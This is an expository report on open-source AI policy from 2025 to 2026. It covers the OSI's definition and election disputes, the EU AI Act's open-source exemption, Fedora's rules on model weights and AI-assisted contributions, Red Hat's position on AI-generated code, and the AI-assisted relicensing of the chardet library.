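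They could agree on repeal without agreeing on what should follow. If the OSI repealed the OSAID and fell back on points 5 and 6, developers would for a time face fewer demands about training data, even though Kuhn objected to the OSAID because it demanded too little. He could accept this on the ground that having no definition is better than having one that officially approves models released without their training data. But after the 5 or 10 years of study, someone would still have to decide whether a model can be open source when its training data is secret, and the two men leaned toward different answers.

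### The March 2025 election

The OSI held two polls in March 2025. Kuhn stood in the one for affiliated organisations, and Fontana in the one for individual members.

A director who accepted the "code of silence" could argue for repeal in board meetings but not in public. Piana explained that directors "may disagree internally but must support final decisions publicly", and called this good governance because directors have a duty to the OSI and weaken it when they contradict it openly. Smith agreed, comparing the rule to the principle of "disagree and commit" at a former employer. Kuhn considered it inconsistent with the practice of other free-software charities.

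Kuhn (2025) wrote in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that after voting closed, but before announcing the winners, the OSI gave candidates 47 hours to sign the board agreement. He said that when Fontana asked about the agreement at the candidates' orientation, Tracy Hinds, then the board chair, confirmed that only winners would need to sign it.

The OSI left three candidates out of the final count. In *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), it explained, without naming them, that two were ineligible because they "did not sign the current board agreement" and that the third had returned it after the deadline. The affiliates cast 47 valid ballots and elected Piana and Ruth Suehle. The individual members cast 148 and elected Smith. The board gained one defender of the OSAID and kept another, and neither Fontana nor Kuhn joined it.

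In April the board acknowledged that it should have checked whether candidates were eligible before voting began, and said that future candidates would sign an agreement when nominated. This would prevent a repeat, but it did not address Kuhn's charge that the OSI had changed the rule after the vote.

It is unclear from the published figures how much support the repeal campaign had. Petitioners asked the OSI to release the full results, as FOSS Force reported in *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025). In July 2025 Kuhn wrote that the OSI was still withholding them.

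### The OSAID and the OSI's elections in 2026

The board cancelled the next election, which would have been held in spring 2026. Only one director, Josh Berkus, opposed the decision, according to the minutes in *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026). The OSI argued in *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) that the elections had always been advisory, with the board making the final appointments, and that many people had understandably expected them to be binding. It called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". A working group surveyed the community and was due in September 2026 to recommend a new way of choosing directors, according to *OSI Governance Survey* (2026). The OSI does not appear to have published the recommendations.

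The OSAID remains in force. At the January meeting one director, Catharina Maracke, said its impact was that a conversation about open-source AI was taking place, thanks to the OSI. The OSI had claimed more for the definition in 2024. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), which the OSI published in November 2026, describes the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. The OSI's website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December, when the OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026).

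## 2025 to 2026: Open models in European law and AI in Fedora

The EU decided how to treat open-source models before the OSI finished the OSAID. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, almost three months before the OSI released version 1.0. Developers of open-source models are partly exempt from the Act's rules if they meet the Act's own conditions. A developer who wrongly relies on the exemption could face a large fine. In guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) noted that from 2 August 2026 it could fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

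### Duties under the AI Act

General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks. The Act's main duties for companies that offer them in the EU are as follows.

| Duty | Does it apply to an open-source model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
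| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer has all five duties and some further ones, whatever the licence. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the exemption does little for developers of the largest open models.

The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that the last two duties remain because a developer can release a model under an open-source licence without revealing much about the training data. The EU now requires some of the disclosure that Arora and Fontana had hoped for in 2023, though a summary can be much vaguer than the OSAID's data information.

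The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no change to the exemption for open-source models. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning products rather than the models inside them. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that this second exemption has little practical effect, because it excludes the kinds of system that most of the Act's obligations cover.

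People who fine-tune an open model rarely take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, they do so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

### What the Commission accepts as open source

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It may require credit and, as copyleft does, require people to distribute modified versions under the same terms. The developer does not have to publish the training data or the training code. The French consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises this as a minimalist definition that does not guarantee anyone can replicate the model.

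The Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence, including those that limit use to non-commercial or research purposes, ban redistribution, or require companies above a certain number of users to get another licence. It also rules out indirect ways of charging, such as making people buy support or offering the model only on a website that carries advertisements. Developers may still sell optional support.

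The Commission is more lenient about safety restrictions. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may restrict uses that pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". The restrictions must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. Point 6 of the Open Source Definition has no such exception, so a licence with safety terms might satisfy the Commission but not the OSI.

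The guidelines also describe open-source licensing as licensing that "makes use of copyright". If Arora and Fontana are right that copyright probably does not cover weights, that description fits model licences badly. A regulator could avoid the problem by looking only at what the terms permit, and the Commission's detailed conditions are mostly about that.

Llama 4 fails the test because of its 700-million-user clause, which closely matches the Commission's example of a disqualifying threshold. Parts of Meta's acceptable-use policy might count as safety terms. But the text in AboutCode, a database of licences, also forbids spam and passing off Llama's outputs as human work, and Meta would find it harder to justify those rules as protecting public safety.

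Meta probably still has duties under the Act for Llama 4's multimodal models, even though it refuses to license them to people and companies based in the EU. The Commission treats a model as outside the Act only if its developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products, and Meta lets Europeans use products that contain the models. However, Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

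Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released under Apache 2.0 without its training data, would probably qualify. Mistral would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. BLOOM is a harder case because its RAIL licence restricts how people use it.

| Model | Open Source Definition | OSAID | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Fails points 5 and 6 | Fails | Fails |
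| Mixtral | Licence passes; people disagree about whether point 2 requires training data | Fails | Probably passes |
| BLOOM | Fails point 6 | Fails because of its licence | Depends on whether its restrictions are proportionate |

The Commission's test reaches the conclusion about Llama that Fontana wanted the OSI to press on regulators in 2025, and it does so on the ground he proposed, the licence alone. The result for Mixtral is what supporters of the OSAID wanted to prevent. Neither side would be pleased with the result for BLOOM. The Commission has relaxed the meaning of "open source" in the way that Arora and Fontana suspected some RAIL supporters wanted, though only to a limited extent and only for this exemption.

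### Model weights in Fedora

Fedora is a free Linux system that Red Hat sponsors. Its governing council normally leaves licence decisions to Red Hat's open-source lawyers, according to Fedora's *License Approval*. Fontana has therefore had to rule on model weights for Fedora as well as argue about them in public.

In early 2024, Fedora developers were preparing packages of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*, kaitlynabdo told Fedora's engineering committee that they were leaving out trained weights because of the copyright lawsuits over AI. The committee referred the developers to Fedora's legal mailing list, where one of them, Tim Flink, asked whether weights were ordinary "content", like images and audio files, and whether packagers had to check the training data.

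Fontana answered that weights were content, since they were "not clearly code, documentation, fonts or firmware" and did not function by themselves. He had thought the engineering committee might want to treat weights like object code, because a training process produces them from data, but the committee seemed not to want to take a position. He said some people in the OSI's discussions believed training data had to be open, but he did not think their debate settled the matter for Fedora. In his view, Fedora could distribute weights without claiming they were open source, as it already did with firmware. He accepted that Fedora could not then reasonably claim to consist entirely of free software.

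He also ruled that packagers did not need to check the training data, since checking it seemed "highly impractical". But he wanted a further review of the first few models and thought it possible, though unlikely, that Fedora would refuse one because of what its developer had or had not disclosed about training.

Fontana was not sure the classification mattered much in practice, but the thread suggests that it does. Stockfish, a chess engine under GPLv3 or later, needs two files of neural-network weights that its developers released under CC0, a licence that grants no patent rights. Fedora now accepts CC0 for content but not for code, so Stockfish would need an exception if weights were code. Fedora's packaging rules also exclude software that has to download code to work. Another participant noted that this rule doesn't mention content, so a package may download weights.

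Fontana approved such downloads as a matter of licensing policy. The same evening he added that some of the weights would break Fedora's rules if Fedora packaged them directly. He saw no right or wrong answer, but thought Fedora should have a consistent position on packages that get around its licensing policy in this way.

Fedora's documentation now lists files of trained parameters as content. It says Fedora is more likely to classify material as content if the material's copyright is doubtful or "thin". This fits the 2023 argument about weights, although the page does not mention Fontana.

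Fedora allows content licences to forbid modification and withhold patent rights, but otherwise holds them to the same standard as code licences. Its *Not-Allowed Licenses* includes Meta's Llama licence and the Creative Commons non-commercial licences. Fedora's *LicenseRef-Llama-2.toml* (2023) records only that Fontana renamed the Llama 2 entry in October 2023, and gives no reasons for the rejection. Mistral's Apache-licensed weights are acceptable.

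These rules can have odd results. Fedora could distribute a model whose licence forbade fine-tuning, even though that model would fail the Open Source Definition, the OSAID and the Commission's test. Yet Fedora would refuse a model that people could modify freely but not use commercially.

### Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions

Fedora has also had to decide whether contributors may use AI to write code. It surveyed its community in the summer of 2024 and later published a draft, the *Council Policy Proposal*, which said "We encourage the use of AI assistants". When readers discussed the draft on LWN (2025), the site's editor pointed out that a second draft was more neutral. The council approved a revised version in October 2025.

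*AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) allows Fedora contributors to use AI but requires them to vouch for the quality, usefulness and licence compliance of what they submit. They must disclose their use of AI when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from a tool, whereas the first draft only encouraged disclosure. Reviewers may use AI for analysis and suggestions, but a person must make the final decision. The policy also forbids using AI to judge somebody's standing in the community, for example when choosing leaders or allocating funds. It leaves out some of the draft's rules, including one that AI features for Fedora's users must be off by default. Neither the draft nor the adopted policy mentions Fontana.

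The LWN discussion was largely about how a contributor could vouch for licence compliance. One commenter observed that contributors usually have no reliable way to get licensing information from a language model. Another replied that this was the AI companies' problem and that volunteers should not have to solve it. The policy does not tell contributors how to check, so they are responsible for licence compliance that they often cannot verify.

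### Red Hat on AI-generated code

Red Hat tried to answer such concerns in an article on the legal issues in AI-assisted development, credited only to Chris Wright, the company's chief technology officer. No source confirms that Fontana co-wrote it, so its arguments are best read as Red Hat's.

Red Hat supports marking substantial AI-generated contributions, for example with an "Assisted-by" line in the record of a change, but not trivial uses such as completing a variable name. It argues that developers would mislead people by presenting a large amount of AI output as purely their own work. The mark alerts reviewers to look carefully but does not help them discover whose code the tool may have copied.

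Red Hat argues that licence notices need little change, because source files have always mixed copyrightable and uncopyrightable code, and the licence has only ever applied to the copyrightable parts. For a repository generated entirely by AI, it suggests a very permissive licence such as the Unlicense, which the maintainers can reconsider once people have added work of their own. FOSS Force (2026) sees a more basic problem in that a developer who holds no copyright in software cannot place it under the GPL or any other open-source licence.

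As with weights, a lack of copyright is a bigger problem for copyleft than for permissive licences. If AI wrote most of a GPL program and the human authors marked those parts, a company could use the marks to find code to copy into a closed product. The authors might have no copyright with which to stop it.

Red Hat also rejects the charge that AI models are "plagiarism machines". It accepts that they sometimes reproduce training data, but says the substantiated claims against GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, typically involved deliberate attempts to make it copy known code. It denies that models are lossy compressions of their training data, and advises developers to turn on tools that detect matches with existing code.

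Critics dispute both points. On LWN, stefanha (2025), in *How to check copyright*, cited a study of 14 language models in which even the best produced code "strikingly similar" to existing open-source code 0.88% to 2.01% of the time. At those rates, a developer who accepted 1,000 pieces of code would get roughly 9 to 20 resembling existing code. Similar code does not always infringe copyright, and the study's tasks may not match everyday work, but a busy project could not dismiss the risk. In the same discussion, pbonzini (2025) argued that model weights still contain the training material in lossy form. The Munich court's ruling supports this for some material, although it concerned song lyrics, not code.

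Some developers object to training even when a model copies nothing, because AI companies profit from their code without accepting the obligations of its licence. Red Hat mentions this objection but mostly answers the one about copying. Arora and Fontana had addressed the objection to training more directly in 2023, writing in Red Hat Research that "any open source license should permit such use" and that a licence forbidding training would depart from open-source norms just as RAIL does. They were more sympathetic to practical remedies, such as letting authors keep their code out of the training data and documenting where generated code comes from.

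Red Hat last discusses the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their work under the project's licence. Some projects have banned AI-assisted contributions, arguing that nobody can honestly certify code of unknown origin. Red Hat replies that the DCO has never required every line to be the contributor's own creative work. It sees the DCO as a promise to take responsibility, which contributors can keep by disclosing their use of AI and checking the output. It compares the fear that AI tools will copy existing code to companies' earlier fear, which proved unfounded, that contributors would hide other people's code in open-source projects.

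The comparison is weaker than Red Hat suggests, because someone who accepts an AI suggestion may not know that it is a copy, whereas someone who copies code by hand usually does. Red Hat does say that projects that ban AI contributions deserve respect.

### Fontana on using AI output

Fontana discussed the same risk in the Red Hat podcast episode *Navigating Data Rights In AI*. He explained that copyright matters because developers necessarily copy their training data. Whether they need permission depends on the law, and in 2023 he and Arora had thought that fair use in the US and data-mining exceptions elsewhere probably helped developers. But he pointed out that the right to train on a work does not include the right to supply a model that reproduces it.

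Fontana compared using a code generator to having someone walk over and drop code of unknown origin into your editor. He advised considering how long the code is and whether any of it looks copied, and searching for it if so. Short or purely functional code is less of a concern, because copyright does not cover function. He called the risk real but warned against exaggerating it, since copying seemed rare. He thought this might be partly because models learn from so much data that an output is unlikely to resemble any one item. The LWN commenter pbonzini argued that bigger models memorise more. Both could be right, because Fontana was talking about the amount of data and pbonzini about the size of the model.

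### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 a dispute arose over whether developers could avoid copyleft by rewriting code with AI. Chardet is a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence related to the GPL. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for more than a decade, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it and released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim an independent rewrite, and had no right to change the licence.

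In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, Willison (2026) reports that Blanchard admitted he had not used a traditional clean-room process, in which the people who write the new code have never seen the old code. Blanchard argued that the result mattered more than the process. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous release, compared with around 80% to 93% for other releases. However, Claude had consulted one file from the old version, and Willison thought it very likely that chardet was in Claude's training data.

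Fontana commented that he did not "currently see any basis" for requiring version 7.0.0 to be under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified copyrightable material that survived from earlier versions, or offered another workable theory of how Blanchard had broken the licence. His conclusion could change if somebody found such material. He said he probably would not have chosen the MIT licence himself, even for a rewrite without AI, but called that irrelevant.

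In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker thought Fontana's copyright analysis was probably right, but that the dispute was also about what open-source developers expect of one another. Copyleft has always allowed independent rewrites, but they used to be expensive enough that most companies found it easier to comply with the licence. Blanchard's experience suggests that this is no longer true for a small library. Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which does not even require people to keep the copyright notice.
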